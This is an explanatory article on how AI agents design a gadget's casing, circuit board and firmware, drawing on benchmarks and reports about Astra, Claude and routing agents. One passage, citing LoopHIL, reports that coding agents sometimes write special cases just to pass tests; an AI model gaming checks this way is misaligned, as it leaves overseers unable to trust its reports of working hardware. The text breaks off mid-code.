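A casing can pass every geometric check and still be ugly or unpleasant to hold. A CAD program will accept a button that a thumb can't reach, or two knobs so close together that turning one moves the other. A designer can express some of these requirements as numbers an agent can test, such as a minimum space between controls, but there's no formula for whether people will like the casing.

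References such as OpenAI's keypad give a model a style to aim for and something to compare its renderings with. But its judgement is still an opinion based on a picture. A picture doesn't show weight, and a casing that looks small on a screen may feel bulky in a pocket.

Parametric CAD makes it easy to get people's opinions on different versions of a casing. An agent can produce versions 16, 18 and 20 mm thick by changing one number, and someone can print all three overnight and pass them round.

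## How does a language model design a circuit board?

Designing a gadget's electronics starts with listing what they must do. An engineer or a model might divide the voice gadget into five functional blocks: power (the USB socket, charging chip and regulator), the microcontroller with its Wi-Fi radio, the microphone, the speaker with its amplifier, and the button with the light. Each block has a main component and the supporting parts that component needs.

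The news accounts don't explain how Astra did this work for OpenAI's device, but researchers and engineers have described several other agents in detail.

### Choosing components

A component's manufacturer publishes a datasheet, which lists the pins, the electrical limits and usually a recommended circuit. *DRCY* (2026), which describes an AI tool for reviewing hardware designs, calls datasheets "the ground truth for the correctness of a design". A language model is trained on many datasheets, but it can easily mix up two chips from the same family with different pin numbers.

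Agents therefore do better to look up parts and pins than to rely on the model's memory. The agent in *pcbGPT* (2026), which turns a plain-language request into a schematic, searches for both. *PCBSchemaGen* (2026) prepares the information in advance. Its software extracts the details of each chip from the datasheet and matches the chip to a schematic symbol and a footprint, which is the pattern of copper pads that the part sits on. An expert then checks the entry against the datasheet's pin table. With a library of 47 components, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 passed 94% of the schematic tests, though the expert had already removed one of the main sources of error.

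Most chips also need supporting parts. A capacitor beside a power pin supplies short bursts of current, and a resistor can hold an unused input at a steady voltage. Anthropic started its hardware work a little over a year before its November 2026 report, when it began working with the circuit-board company Diode Computers to train Claude on tasks such as reading a chip's datasheet and working out which supporting parts the chip needs to run.

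A language model can easily leave small things out of a design. In *Vibe-Coding a PCB*, the electronics blogger atomic14 describes opening a board by Claude in KiCad and finding all the components but no connections between them. After a reminder, Claude connected them but left out a capacitor on the microcontroller's enable pin, where a resistor and a capacitor normally delay the start until the supply is steady. The blogger also replaced a 330-ohm resistor with a 10,000-ohm one. In a delay circuit, that change would make the delay about 30 times longer, because the delay is roughly the resistance times the capacitance. With a 1-microfarad capacitor, 330 ohms gives a third of a millisecond and 10,000 ohms gives 10 milliseconds.

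### A regulator that runs hot

Some choices come down to arithmetic. Suppose the voice gadget is running from a USB socket at 5 V, and its 3.3 V parts draw 300 mA while the Wi-Fi is busy. The simplest way to lower the voltage is a linear regulator, which turns the excess into heat:

(5 − 3.3) V × 0.3 A = 0.51 W

If the regulator warms by 100 °C per watt, it will run about 51 °C hotter than the air around it, which means it would reach 91 °C in a closed casing at 40 °C. The 100 °C figure is an assumption, and the real one depends on the package and on how much copper the layout engineer leaves around it to spread the heat. Many regulators can withstand 91 °C, but a part that hot shouldn't sit next to a lithium battery.

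A switching regulator turns the current on and off rapidly and smooths the result with a coil. At an assumed efficiency of 90%, it would take in 1.1 W to deliver the same 0.99 W, lose 0.11 W and warm by about 11 °C. But it needs more parts and a more careful layout, and its electrical noise can leak into the microphone's signal.

The answer may be different on battery power. At 3.7 V and the gadget's average of 100 mA, a linear regulator loses only 0.04 W, so heat is no longer a problem. But some linear regulators, including the AMS1117 used on atomic14's board, need an input about 1 V higher than their output, and a full lithium cell is only 0.9 V above 3.3 V. The AMS1117 works well from USB, where it has 1.7 V to spare, but if an agent copied it into a battery-powered gadget, the supply would sag even with a full battery.

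### Writing the circuit as code

Once the agent has chosen the parts, it has to record how they connect. Engineers call each electrical connection between two or more pins a net, and the complete list a netlist. Part of the voice gadget's netlist might look like this:

```
3V3        regulator.OUT, mcu.VDD, microphone.VDD, C1.1, C2.1
GND        regulator.GND, mcu.GND, microphone.GND, C1.2, C2.2
MIC_DATA   microphone.DATA, mcu.pin4
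```

*PCB-QA* (2026) points out that a netlist exported from KiCad doesn't describe how the components behave.

An agent can draw the schematic on the screen or write a program that generates the connections. *Can AI Now Design PCBs That Just Work?* (Posch, 2026) describes atopile, a system for creating KiCad boards from code that is aimed largely at AI agents. Its developers also run EEBench, an engineering benchmark on which Astra scored 69.3%. The pcbGPT agent writes its circuits in Python. Software runs the code, exports the result to KiCad, checks it and returns any errors for the agent to fix.

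The regulator from the last example could become a reusable block. This is pseudocode, not atopile's own syntax:

```
block supply_3v3(input, output, ground):
    U1 = linear_regulator(output_voltage = 3.3 V)
    C1 = capacitor(1 µF)
    C2 = capacitor(1 µF)
    connect(input,  U1.IN,  C1.1)
    connect(output, U1.OUT, C2.1)
    connect(ground, U1.GND, C1.2, C2.2)
    require (input.voltage - 3.3 V) * 0.3 A * 100 °C/W < 40 °C
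```

With a 5 V input, the last line stops the program because the regulator would warm by 51 °C. An ordinary schematic might not include that temperature requirement, leaving it known only to the engineer.

Code can also define the layout. *kicad-pycbnew* (2026), a Python framework for particle-detector electronics, lets users define a whole board in a script and writes the KiCad board file directly. But human reviewers are used to diagrams, which code-based tools don't always produce. atomic14 would have had to go back to an old version of KiCad to get a schematic.

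### Why layout is hard

The netlist specifies which pins must connect, but the parts can be arranged in an enormous number of ways. If a board has 40 parts and each can face in four directions, there are 4⁴⁰, or about 10²⁴, combinations of directions alone. Moving one part also changes every track that leads to it and may block others. A layout program can estimate the quality of a placement by adding up the straight-line distances between connected pins, but a placement with a low total can still require too many tracks to pass through one gap.

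Routing is hard because tracks on the same layer can't cross. A track from the left edge of a board to the right edge, for example, cuts that layer in two, so a track from top to bottom has to change layers through a plated hole called a via. The via takes up space on both layers, and the track then blocks other tracks on the second layer.

The order in which a router lays the tracks also matters, because a track that takes the shortest path early on may block a pad that another track needs later. Fifty connections have about 3 × 10⁶⁴ possible orders, so the router has to pick one by rule of thumb and reroute tracks when that order fails.

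### Connections with special needs

Besides a clear path, some tracks need a particular width and spacing. A USB 2.0 cable carries data on a pair of wires, and the receiver reads the difference in voltage between them. If the two tracks connected to those wires run side by side, most interference affects both equally and cancels out. Their width and spacing also determine their impedance, the ratio of voltage to current in a fast signal, and an abrupt change in impedance reflects part of the signal. Ethernet uses pairs for the same reasons.

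A badly routed pair of tracks matters more at higher data rates. Signals on a typical board travel about 150 mm per nanosecond, so a track 10 mm longer than its partner delivers its signal about 0.07 nanoseconds late. That delay is 3% of the time for one bit at USB's 480 megabits per second, and less than 0.1% at 12 megabits per second. A slow device like a keypad would probably tolerate a badly routed pair that a fast device would not.

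Layout engineers usually fill the unused parts of a board with copper connected to ground, but a Wi-Fi antenna needs empty space because copper under it weakens its signal. The Wi-Fi radio can also interfere with a microphone. Many microphones produce only a tiny voltage, and the radio draws current in bursts that can cause an audible buzz if it shares a poor ground connection with the microphone.

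Power tracks need to be wide. A track 50 mm long and 0.2 mm wide, in copper of the usual thickness, has a resistance of roughly 0.12 ohms. If the speaker's amplifier briefly draws 1 A, the supply at the far end drops by 0.12 V. Making the track 1 mm wide cuts the drop to a fifth of that. But a plain netlist doesn't list currents, so a router with a single default width will make the power track as thin as the button's.

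### Autorouters and trained routers

Programs have routed boards for decades. C. Y. Lee published the classic method in 1961. The program divides the board into small squares and numbers them outward from the starting pad, with 1 for the adjacent squares, 2 for the next ones and so on, skipping any that are occupied. When the numbers reach the target pad, the program follows them back down to 1, which gives a shortest path. Later autorouters added penalties for vias and crowded areas, and they can remove a track that is in the way and try again.

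According to *PCBWORLD* (Song, Bae and colleagues, 2026), industry still relies mainly on such routers, but they rarely finish a complex production board without help. *Improving An Autorouter With A Hexagonal Grid* (Beckendorf, 2026) calls their reliability questionable. Newer ones can be very specialised. *GPU-Accelerated Autorouter Handles Monstrous PCB Designs* (Papp, 2026) describes OrthoRoute, which its maker built for a board with thousands of nets that would have taken months to route by hand. When Song and colleagues ran OrthoRoute on 99 small boards, it completed two without errors.

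Song and colleagues, at LG AI Research, also trained a small neural network to route by trial and error. It chooses actions such as "start at this pad" or "run a track to that point", and KiCad's own routing engine draws the copper. The score for a board is

−(penalty for rule violations + *a* × track length + *b* × number of vias)

and training makes the actions that raise it more likely. The researchers can change the router's habits through the weights. Raising *b* from 0 to 0.1 reduced the average number of vias from about 4 to 2.3. The network had practised only on invented boards with four to six nets. It did better than the established autorouter Freerouting on small real boards but worse on medium-sized ones.

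### Language-model agents in KiCad

The same researchers gave GPT-5.4 three ways to route the small boards, with five attempts at each board. It got 2% of the boards right when it wrote the tracks directly as text in the board file, 19% when it planned a full sequence of KiCad routing actions in advance, and 65% when it took one action at a time and saw the updated board after each. So although a KiCad file is text, a language model routes a board poorly by writing that text. It needs an engine that keeps the tracks a legal distance apart.

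Acting one step at a time is slow, however, and GPT-5.4 didn't complete any of the ten medium-sized boards this way. *PCBRouteAgent* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) has a simple program make the first plan instead. A net with four separate pads has six possible links but needs only three, so the program picks three that join all the pads, mainly by keeping the total distance short. It schedules the shorter nets first and gives each link a rough corridor across the board. KiCad's router then draws the tracks, pushing other tracks aside or going around obstacles.

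The language model steps in when a track gets stuck. It receives pictures of the original board and a report on where the track stopped, what is blocking it and where a via would fit. It can then move the corridor, change the order or send the track to the other layer. The report also lists routes that have already failed, with an instruction not to propose them again.

The table shows the percentage of boards each method completed without rule violations, as Zhang and colleagues reported. Each board counted once, although the new agent's result for medium boards includes some retries after the model failed to give a usable response.

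| Method | 99 small boards | 10 medium boards | 10 large boards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freerouting | 75 | 64 | 30 |
| Song and colleagues' trained router | 68 | 21 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4, one action at a time | 42 | 0 | Not tested |
| PCBRouteAgent without a language model | 54 | 0 | 0 |
| PCBRouteAgent with Claude Opus 5.5 | 95 | 100 | 40 |

The language model clearly helps, because the same system without it completed none of the medium or large boards. But the setup matters as much as the model. With the much smaller Claude Haiku 5.5, PCBRouteAgent completed 93% of the small boards and called the model 172 times over the whole benchmark. When Haiku chose every action itself, it completed 34% of the small boards and was called 22,529 times over the whole benchmark.

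The agent beat Freerouting on large boards by only one board out of ten. It made about 95% of the connections on those boards, but one missing connection can ruin a board.

Both papers also started from boards with the parts already placed, whereas Astra had to place the parts itself for OpenAI's device. Neither paper tested Astra, so its routing could be much better than GPT-5.4's.

OpenAI's launch demonstration showed Astra working in KiCad itself. Song and colleagues see three problems with routing through the screen: pixels only approximate the exact geometry, agents' cursor control is unreliable, and redrawing the picture at every step takes time. They wrote that two months before Astra's release, so cursor control may have improved since, but the other two problems don't depend on the model.

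### How Claude untangled its boards

A good layout engineer sometimes changes the circuit to make routing easier. EconoTimes' *Diode Computers Builds Three Devices From Claude Fable 5.2 Designs* (2026) describes Anthropic's model doing this in a project with Diode that produced three working prototypes. While designing a speakerphone, Claude moved signals to other pins on a chip, which relieved congestion and freed space on the board.

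For example, suppose four tracks leave the microcontroller in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and have to reach the chip opposite in the order 4, 3, 2, 1. Every track crosses every other, which makes 4 × 3 ÷ 2 = 6 crossings. If the microcontroller allows any of the four signals on any of the four pins, the agent can reverse their order and remove all six crossings without moving a part. It can't do this with power pins, and often can't with USB pins, because the microcontroller's maker has fixed their functions.

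Swapping pins also caused the voice gadget to record silence, because the firmware still used the old pin number. Claude wrote the firmware for its devices as well, so it could update both the board and the code. An agent that designs only the board has to report the swap to whoever writes the code.

For the second device, a voice-assistant hub, Claude redrew paths where connections crossed. It also specified the routes and spacing of the paired USB and Ethernet tracks to preserve the timing of their signals. PCBRouteAgent doesn't plan for these pairs. On one board with a USB socket, it completed all 55 connections but sent the two USB data tracks along separate paths. KiCad's basic design rules allow that, so the board still counted as clean.

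Anthropic's models have improved quickly at designing circuit boards. The company says the models it tried a little over a year earlier couldn't reliably lay out a board. Fable 5.2 scored 69% on PCB Gym, an internal test of placement and routing, compared with 25% for Fable 5.

### What the checks establish

An agent can run three kinds of automatic check before anyone orders a board.

The electrical rule check searches the schematic for mistakes such as an input with nothing driving it or two conflicting outputs on the same net. It depends on the library's label for each pin, so it can miss a real conflict if an output is labelled as an input. It also won't detect a wrong component value, such as a 330-ohm resistor in place of a 10,000-ohm one.

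The design rule check works on the layout, and Song and colleagues' benchmark counts 38 kinds of violation. But the check tests only the limits somebody has entered, so copper under the antenna will pass if nobody has marked that area as forbidden. These checks also miss some interference problems, which were the subject of a December column in the trade magazine Printed Circuit Design & Fab/Circuits Assembly (2026).

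Circuit simulation calculates a circuit's voltages and currents over time. It could show the enable pin rising after a third of a millisecond instead of ten milliseconds, and the agent could compare that with the datasheet. But a simulation needs a mathematical model of each component. *PCB-QA* notes that KiCad's exported files can't always go straight into the free simulator ngspice, because some components need models that an engineer has to define by hand. Simulating a microcontroller together with its firmware is even harder.

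*EDA Bench* shows that a board can look plausible and still be far from working. Agents had to rebuild 35 open-hardware designs as KiCad projects. The grading software extracted the copper layout from each finished board, estimated the electrical effects of the tracks, simulated the circuit and measured its behaviour at the connectors. The best agent built 21 of the 35 boards but failed most of the functional checks and scored 4.58% overall. The original designs all got full marks, so the tests were possible to pass. The task was much harder than PCBSchemaGen's, which covered only schematics and came with an expert-checked parts library.

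### A board that passes and still fails

When the checks find no errors, the agent can export the fabrication files from KiCad. Software can check that the placement file, which gives each component's position, lists the same parts as the bill of materials.

Suppose the voice gadget stores its sounds in a memory chip with eight legs. Such chips come in a narrow package, about 6.0 mm across between the tips of opposite legs, and a wide one, about 7.9 mm across. Both have four legs on each side, 1.27 mm apart, and the legs can have the same functions in the same order. The agent finds the wide version in stock and puts its order number in the bill of materials, but the layout still has the footprint for the narrow one.

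The electrical rule check passes because the connections are correct. The design rule check passes because the pads meet the spacing rules. A circuit simulation doesn't include the package. The bill of materials lists one memory chip, which matches the placement file, and the placement file gives the intended position. But when the assembler puts the chip on the board, the legs on each side stick out almost a millimetre too far and miss most of their pads.

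If the chip comes in the narrow version, the mistake can be fixed by ordering that cheap part. Otherwise the board has to be laid out and manufactured again. A human engineer can catch the mistake by printing the layout at full size and setting the real chip on the paper. An agent can catch it by comparing the 7.9 mm in the datasheet's package drawing with the pad positions in the footprint file, if it checks the exact part on order.

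## How does a language model write a device's firmware?

Language models are trained far more on writing code than on routing the copper traces of a circuit board, and an agent can correct and recompile a program in seconds. But firmware has to match the particular circuit it runs on, and the compiler can't check whether it does.

### What the firmware has to do

When the voice gadget gets power, its firmware sets up the chip and assigns each pin a function, such as reading the button, driving the light or receiving sound from the microphone.

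When the button is pressed, its metal contacts bounce for a few milliseconds, which the chip can register as several presses. The firmware typically waits about 20 ms for the signal to settle.

While the owner holds the button, the firmware has to collect sound, send it over Wi-Fi and keep the light pulsing. If it did these jobs one after another, a slow network would leave gaps in the recording. Many microcontrollers therefore have a separate circuit that copies sound samples into memory while the processor does something else.

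The firmware also has to recover from errors without a person's help. When the Wi-Fi drops out, it should try to reconnect, waiting a little longer each time. If the program freezes, a watchdog timer can restart the chip. The timer counts down continuously, and working firmware keeps resetting it before it reaches zero.

Updating the firmware is risky because a power cut halfway through could stop the gadget from working. A careful design has room for two copies of the firmware. The gadget writes the new version over the older copy, starts the new version, and goes back to the previous one if the new one can't connect.

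### How much memory and bandwidth sound needs

The gadget samples sound 16,000 times a second, and each sample takes 16 bits, or 2 bytes:

16,000 × 2 = 32,000 bytes a second, or 32 kB

The firmware holds the samples in a buffer, a block of memory, until it can send them. A buffer for 100 milliseconds of samples takes 32,000 bytes per second × 0.1 seconds = 3,200 bytes, or 3.2 kB. Firmware often uses two buffers, 6.4 kB in total, so that one can fill while the other empties.

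That rules out some chips. The ATmega328P, the microcontroller on the classic Arduino Uno hobby board, has 2 kB of working memory, enough for 64 milliseconds of sound and nothing else. The ESP32-S3, a popular chip with Wi-Fi and Bluetooth, has 512 kB. It can easily hold the extra 16 kB of sound that builds up during a half-second network stall. But a ten-second question takes 320 kB, so storing the whole recording before sending it would leave little room for the Wi-Fi software.

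The same figure affects the choice of connection. A basic serial link at 115,200 bits a second uses ten bits to send each byte, so it carries about 11.5 kB a second, roughly a third of what the sound needs. Compressing each sample to 4 bits cuts the sound to 8 kB a second, which fits. Wi-Fi and even a slow USB connection can easily carry the sound uncompressed.

Bluetooth Low Energy, the low-power version of Bluetooth, is harder to judge. Its radio sends one or two million bits a second, but gaps between packets use up much of that capacity, and the usable rate also depends on the computer at the other end. An engineer would want to measure that rate or compress the sound first.

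An agent should do these sums before it chooses the parts, because firmware can't add memory to a finished board.

### Matching the code to the schematic

The firmware must specify which pin each part is connected to and which voltage means "on". The gadget's button might connect its pin to ground when pressed, making the pin read 0, with a resistor holding the pin at 3.3 V the rest of the time, making it read 1. If the code treats 1 as pressed, the gadget records whenever the button is released and stops when its owner presses it to talk.

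An agent that holds both the schematic and the code can generate a pin table from the netlist:

```
# generated from the netlist: do not edit by hand
MIC_DATA = 17
BUTTON   = 5     # reads 0 when pressed
LIGHT    = 8     # 1 turns it on
```

If the microphone moved from pin 4 to pin 17, the change that made the gadget record silence, the next build would now update the code. The script also needs the chip's datasheet, because the pin numbers in the code often differ from the ones on the package. An agent could still change the board without running the script, so the build should stop with an error if the table and the netlist don't match.

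*EmbedAgent* (2025) tests language models on this kind of work. In some tasks, the model gets a circuit schematic and a task description and must write the matching code. In others, it must move both the circuit and the code to a different board, for example from an Arduino to an ESP32.

### The interface as a set of states

The easiest way to design a small gadget's interface is to list its states and the rules for moving between them. This table is for a version of the voice gadget that talks to a coding agent.

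| State | Light | What the button does | What happens next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | Off | Hold to talk | Listening, when the owner presses |
| Listening | Pulsing blue | Release to send | Working, on release |
| Working | Slow white blink | Nothing | Idle when the agent finishes, or needs approval when it asks permission |
| Needs approval | Yellow | Short press allows, long press refuses | Working, after an answer |
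| Error | Red | Press to reconnect | Idle, once the link is back |

The table has no rule for entering the error state if the link fails while the agent is working. Code written from it would compile, but after such a failure the light would blink white forever.

The owner can also approve a command by accident. Suppose the agent finishes a job and the owner reaches for the button to ask for something else. If a permission request for a second job appears just before the press, the owner approves the command without reading it. The firmware can reduce that risk by ignoring presses for the first half-second after a request appears.

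Espressif, which makes the ESP32 chip, has published a working design for a similar gadget. *Building an OpenCode Companion with ESP-BLE-UART and ESP-VoCat* (2026) describes a device with a round screen and a single button for controlling OpenCode, another coding agent. A click approves one permission request, and a long press or no answer rejects it. OpenCode also rejects the request if any part of the connection fails. A simpler version has only lights: blinking green for running, steady green for finished, yellow for waiting and red for an error. Its users have to answer permission requests at the computer.

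### Claude Desktop Buddy

Anthropic has published the code and message format for a gadget of this kind. CNX Software's *Anthropic’s open-source Claude Desktop Buddy turns ESP32-S3 devices into interactive AI desk* reports that the project grew out of an April Fools' joke and that the company released the code in late April 2026. The code runs on the M5StickC Plus, a ready-made device that costs about $30 and has a screen, buttons and a motion sensor. An animated pet sleeps when there's no connection, sweats while Claude is working and becomes alert when Claude needs permission. The front button approves the request and the right button denies it.

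The board maker LILYGO hosts a copy of the message format. According to LILYGO's *Hardware Buddy BLE Protocol*, the Claude desktop app sends short text messages over Bluetooth Low Energy whenever something changes, and at least every ten seconds. Each message includes the number of sessions running and waiting, and the details of any permission request. Firmware could turn this into a state with a few lines of pseudocode:

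```
if no message for 30 seconds:        state = disconnected
else if message contains a request:  state = needs_approval
else if running > 0:                 state = working
else:                                state = idle
```

The order matters because one session can be running while another waits for permission. If the third line came before the second, the running session would hide the request.

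To approve a request, the device sends back the request's ID with the word "once", and the ID must match exactly. If the firmware records which request was on the screen, a late press can't approve a newer one. Pairing with a six-digit code encrypts the link, which is a sensible precaution for a device that can approve an agent's commands.

Bluetooth may split a long message into several packets, so the firmware has to collect bytes until it reaches the end of a line. An agent that tests only with short messages could easily miss this, and the firmware would then fail on the first long permission request.

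The format has no message for sending sound, so the pet has no listening state and the data rate is very low. LILYGO's example message is about 230 bytes, and sending one every ten seconds takes less than a thousandth of the voice gadget's data rate of 32 kB a second.

### How OpenAI's device might connect to Codex

Much less is public about OpenAI's device. 凤凰网 names no chip, type of connection or message format.

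Outside programs typically connect to Codex through its App Server, a background program that runs the agent. Chen (2026), in *Unlocking the Codex harness*, explains that when Codex needs approval, the server sends a request and pauses until the other program replies "allow" or "deny". OpenAI's technical documentation, *Codex App Server*, lists statuses including "idle", "active" and "systemError", which fit easily into a gadget's table of states.

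By default, the App Server exchanges messages only with a program that starts it on the same computer. OpenAI describes the server's network option as experimental and unsupported, so a gadget would usually need a helper program on the computer to relay messages between the gadget and the server. The models in the documentation accept text and images, so a voice gadget would also need software to turn speech into text.

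Astra could plausibly have written all of this. Chen reports that Codex can do much of the work of connecting a new program if given the message definitions and documentation, and that many teams quickly got a connection working.

### Testing before the board exists

An agent can start testing the firmware long before the factory delivers a board. Compiling catches mistakes in the code's grammar and types. An emulator, a program that imitates the microcontroller, can then run the compiled firmware on an ordinary computer.

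In *EmbedGym*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much each kind of test helps. They gave eight models 598 firmware tasks, each with a description of what the device should do and a table of its pin connections. Hidden tests then changed the inputs at set times and checked how the emulated hardware responded. For example, a test might raise a temperature sensor's reading to 31 °C, press a button and check that the display shows 31.

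| What the agent could use while working | Tasks passed |
|---|---|
| Compiler only | 79.9% |
| Compiler, plus an emulator that returned the firmware's printed messages | 80.8% |
| The same, plus control of buttons and sensors and a view of the hardware's state | 89.1% |

With only the compiler, 99.7% of the programs compiled, but about a fifth of those failed the hidden tests.

Reading the firmware's messages barely helped because many faults don't show up while the hardware is idle. In one task, the code had to switch a light sensor between ultraviolet and visible light, but it wrote the wrong setting and never entered ultraviolet mode. The agent accepted the constant ultraviolet reading of zero because that is normal indoors. When the agent could set the ultraviolet level itself, the reading stayed at zero, which revealed the fault. In a group of 309 tasks that succeeded because of this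 extra control, a third had originally had reversed logic, such as a pin that was on when it should have been off, which is also the kind of mistake behind the button that records all day.

With full control of the emulator, the best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, passed 98.2% of the tasks at about three cents each. The researchers didn't test Astra, and audio isn't one of their six task categories, so the result is only a rough guide to OpenAI's device. But it suggests that writing ordinary firmware is one of the easier parts of the job for a current model, as long as the model can test its work properly.

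Many of the remaining failures came from poor testing. In 43% of them, the agent overlooked a fault that was visible in its own test output. In another 35%, it tried only normal inputs.

Longer-running control programs are also a good test, because the firmware has to respond correctly as conditions change. In *Closed-Loop Evaluation of LLM Agents for Embedded Software Development*, García-Carrasco, García-Carrasco and colleagues (2026) set five such tasks on a simulated ESP32, starting with filling and draining a tank. They ran seven models on each task with four levels of feedback, three times each, for 420 runs. GPT-5.4 did best but still failed some runs. The hidden tests included sensor readings that had stopped updating and steps that took too long. A gadget faces a similar problem when its last message from Codex was "working" and nothing has arrived since.

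An emulator is a good but imperfect substitute for a real board. When Zhao and colleagues loaded 60 of the programs onto real boards, 59 behaved as they had in the emulator. The other failed in the emulator but worked on the board. It skipped a step that the compass chip's datasheet requires, but the board had a cheap clone of the chip that worked without that step.

A development board, the next step up, is a ready-made board with the same microcontroller. An engineer can wire a button and a microphone to it in an afternoon, then run the firmware with real sound and Wi-Fi while the custom board is still at the factory. OpenAI's prototypes took up to a month to arrive, which would have left plenty of time for this, though neither news account mentions a development board.

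Start-up is worth testing on a real board. Zhao and colleagues found that an ESP32-S3 takes 0.4 to 0.5 seconds after power-on to reach the developer's code, compared with 4 microseconds for the simpler ATmega chips. The firmware can't keep the speaker's amplifier off during this delay, so the board may need a resistor to keep it off. Otherwise, the speaker could pop every time the gadget starts.

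### First power-up

When the real board arrives, an engineer usually checks for a short circuit between power and ground, then connects a supply with a low current limit. If the 3.3 V supply measures correctly, the engineer loads a small program that blinks the light, then tests the button, microphone, speaker and radio one at a time. Espressif's tutorial takes the same approach to Bluetooth. Its first program sends back whatever text it receives, which tests the link before the rest of the firmware depends on it.

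An engineer can give the measurements straight back to the model. Suppose the gadget restarts whenever the Wi-Fi comes on, and the engineer finds that the 3.3 V supply drops to 2.6 V at that moment. The likely cause is the power circuit, but an agent working from the code alone might spend hours rewriting the Wi-Fi routine. With the measurement, the agent could turn down the radio's power as a stopgap, which would shorten its range, and add a larger capacitor to the next version of the board.

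Agents can already do parts of this themselves. *LoopHIL* (2026) describes recent agents that load code onto real boards and read the messages the boards send back, and a related project that also gives the model measurements of current, energy and temperature.

*LoopHIL* also warns that it is risky to grade an agent on measurements the agent produces, because coding agents sometimes write special cases just to pass a test. Firmware that prints "microphone OK" is therefore weak evidence that the microphone works. It's safer for a person to play a known tone into the microphone and listen to the recording.

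## Why was the design not ready for production?

Astra's design was good enough for a small batch of prototypes, but it still needed several rounds of review and revision before mass production, according to 凤凰网. OpenAI admitted that Astra hadn't always accounted for tolerances, important assembly details or the limits of what the manufacturer could make. The company added that these faults had helped it see where future models need to improve.

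In *OpenAI puso a GPT-6 y Astra a diseñar un dispositivo electrónico*, a report for the Spanish edition of Gizmodo, Parolari (2026) writes that engineers had already made the revisions after the problems appeared at the production stage. If so, the condition that nobody edit the design directly may have held only for the prototypes. Parolari also writes that the prototype worked, but doesn't describe any tests.

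When OpenAI released Astra, Posch asked whether its KiCad boards were ready for a factory or "just a nifty party trick". A factory did build the device from an Astra design, but it was not ready to sell.

The news accounts give no example of any of the three faults. The examples below are illustrations, using the imaginary voice gadget.

### Walls that stick in the mould

The shell in the earlier CAD script has perfectly upright walls. A 3D printer can make those, but factories usually mass-produce plastic casings by injection moulding. A machine forces molten plastic into a metal mould, the plastic shrinks onto the metal as it cools, and pins push the part out. An upright wall scrapes against the metal the whole way out. Manufacturers therefore ask for draft, a slope of perhaps 1° in the walls, which lets the part come free as soon as it moves.

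Adding draft changes other dimensions. The gadget's board rests on posts 5 mm above the floor of the shell, which puts it 13 mm below the rim. If the cavity keeps its planned width at the rim, each wall will be closer to the board by

13 mm × tan 1° = 0.23 mm

and the 0.5 mm gap around the board shrinks to 0.27 mm.

An agent can draw a sloped wall as easily as an upright one, but it has to know that the factory will mould the part and how much slope the factory requires for that plastic and surface. Circuit boards have similar limits. If a board factory can't reliably make gaps narrower than 0.15 mm between tracks, it will reject a layout with 0.1 mm gaps, even if the layout passed a design rule check set to 0.1 mm.

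Engineers call this kind of work design for manufacture, which means adapting a product to the process that will make it.

### Why a socket misses its opening

A USB-C socket is about 9 mm wide and the opening in the gadget's shell is 10 mm wide, which leaves about 0.5 mm of clearance on each side. The factory may solder the socket 0.2 mm to one side of its intended position on the board. The board may sit 0.5 mm off centre, because the original design leaves that much space around it, and the opening itself may be 0.2 mm off. If these errors are all in the same direction, they add up to 0.9 mm, which is more than the clearance.

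In the worst case, all three errors push the socket and the opening apart:

0.2 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.9 mm

The socket would then overlap the wall by 0.4 mm.

All three errors will rarely reach their limits together, so engineers often use the root-sum-square instead. They square the errors, add them and take the square root:

√(0.2² + 0.5² + 0.2²) = √0.33 ≈ 0.57 mm

This assumes the errors are independent and cluster around zero. If 99.7% of parts are within each limit, 99.7% of finished gadgets will have a total error below 0.57 mm. Both answers exceed 0.5 mm, so the opening is too narrow.

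The number of faulty gadgets depends heavily on how the errors vary within their limits.

| How the errors vary | Gadgets with more than 0.5 mm of error |
|---|---|
| All three cluster around zero | About 0.9% |
| Every position within the limits is equally likely | About 13% |
| Every board sits against the same side, and the other two errors cluster around zero | About 50% |

The case in the last row could easily happen if every worker on the assembly line pushes the board in with the same hand. Keil describes this kind of failure, in which every part meets its drawing but the assembly doesn't fit. A worker could often slide the board across before tightening the screws, but that adds time to the assembly of every gadget.

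Widening the opening to 11 mm would solve the problem but leave an ugly gap. A neater solution is to add two pins to the shell that fit closely into holes in the board. If the pins let the board move only 0.1 mm, the worst case falls to 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.5 mm, and the existing opening is just wide enough.

### Wires that nobody drew

Suppose the gadget's speaker is in the lid and plugs into the board. The two are 15 mm apart when the lid is on, so an agent might specify a 20 mm wire. But the worker has to plug the speaker in while the lid is lying beside the shell, which might take 70 mm of wire. The design then needs room for the extra wire when the lid closes. If the wire lies over a screw post, the lid will crush it.

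A collision check won't detect a part hitting a wire if the wire isn't in the CAD assembly, and engineers often leave out flexible parts such as wires, tape and foam. The factory also needs assembly details that the shapes of the parts don't show, such as how tight the screws should be, how long the glue takes to set and whether the battery goes in before or after the board.

### Why models miss these faults

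Many manufacturers share their exact limits only with customers, and the limits can change when a factory buys a new machine or switches to another plastic. A language model may have learned typical values in training, but those will be wrong for some factories.

Astra may also have lacked information it needed. It's unclear from the accounts whether the two team members had picked a manufacturer before the design started, or whether they gave Astra the manufacturer's rules. If they didn't, a human engineer with the same information might have made some of the same mistakes, though an experienced one would probably have asked for the rules.

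Even with a perfect CAD file, the factory has choices to make. Keil gives the example of a metal bracket cut by a computer-controlled machine. A machinist uses separate software to turn the engineer's file into instructions for the machine, and chooses the starting block, how to hold it, the tools and the cutting strategy. Those choices introduce variation that isn't in the file.

Parts don't always match their datasheets, as one hobbyist found when measuring the parts for an AI-designed device. A supplier may have changed a connector slightly since publishing the drawing, or the datasheet may give a battery's size when new but not how much it swells with age.

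CAD software doesn't show this variation because it normally displays every part at its nominal size. Every time an agent renders the gadget, the socket appears exactly in the middle of its opening. Training doesn't account for the variation either if it rewards a model only for matching the nominal shape.

In *How AI-Driven Design Tools Are Missing the Mechanical Reality of Robotics*, Yadav (2026) similarly argues that AI tools for robotics are excellent at generating designs, but that motion, variation and manufacturing continue to expose their limits.

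### What would help

The simplest remedy is to choose the manufacturer first and give the agent the manufacturer's rules. Some of them, such as the minimum gap between tracks, can go into KiCad's design rule check.

An agent can also check the casing with a script that lists any wall with less than 1° of draft relative to the direction in which the mould opens. The script can also look for walls that are too thin, and for hooks or side openings that would trap the part in a simple two-piece mould. These checks take little effort to run, but somebody has to supply the right limits.

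For tolerances, the agent can simulate many slightly different gadgets instead of checking one perfect one:

```
repeat 100,000 times:
    socket  = random error, within 0.2 mm either way
    board   = random error, within 0.5 mm either way
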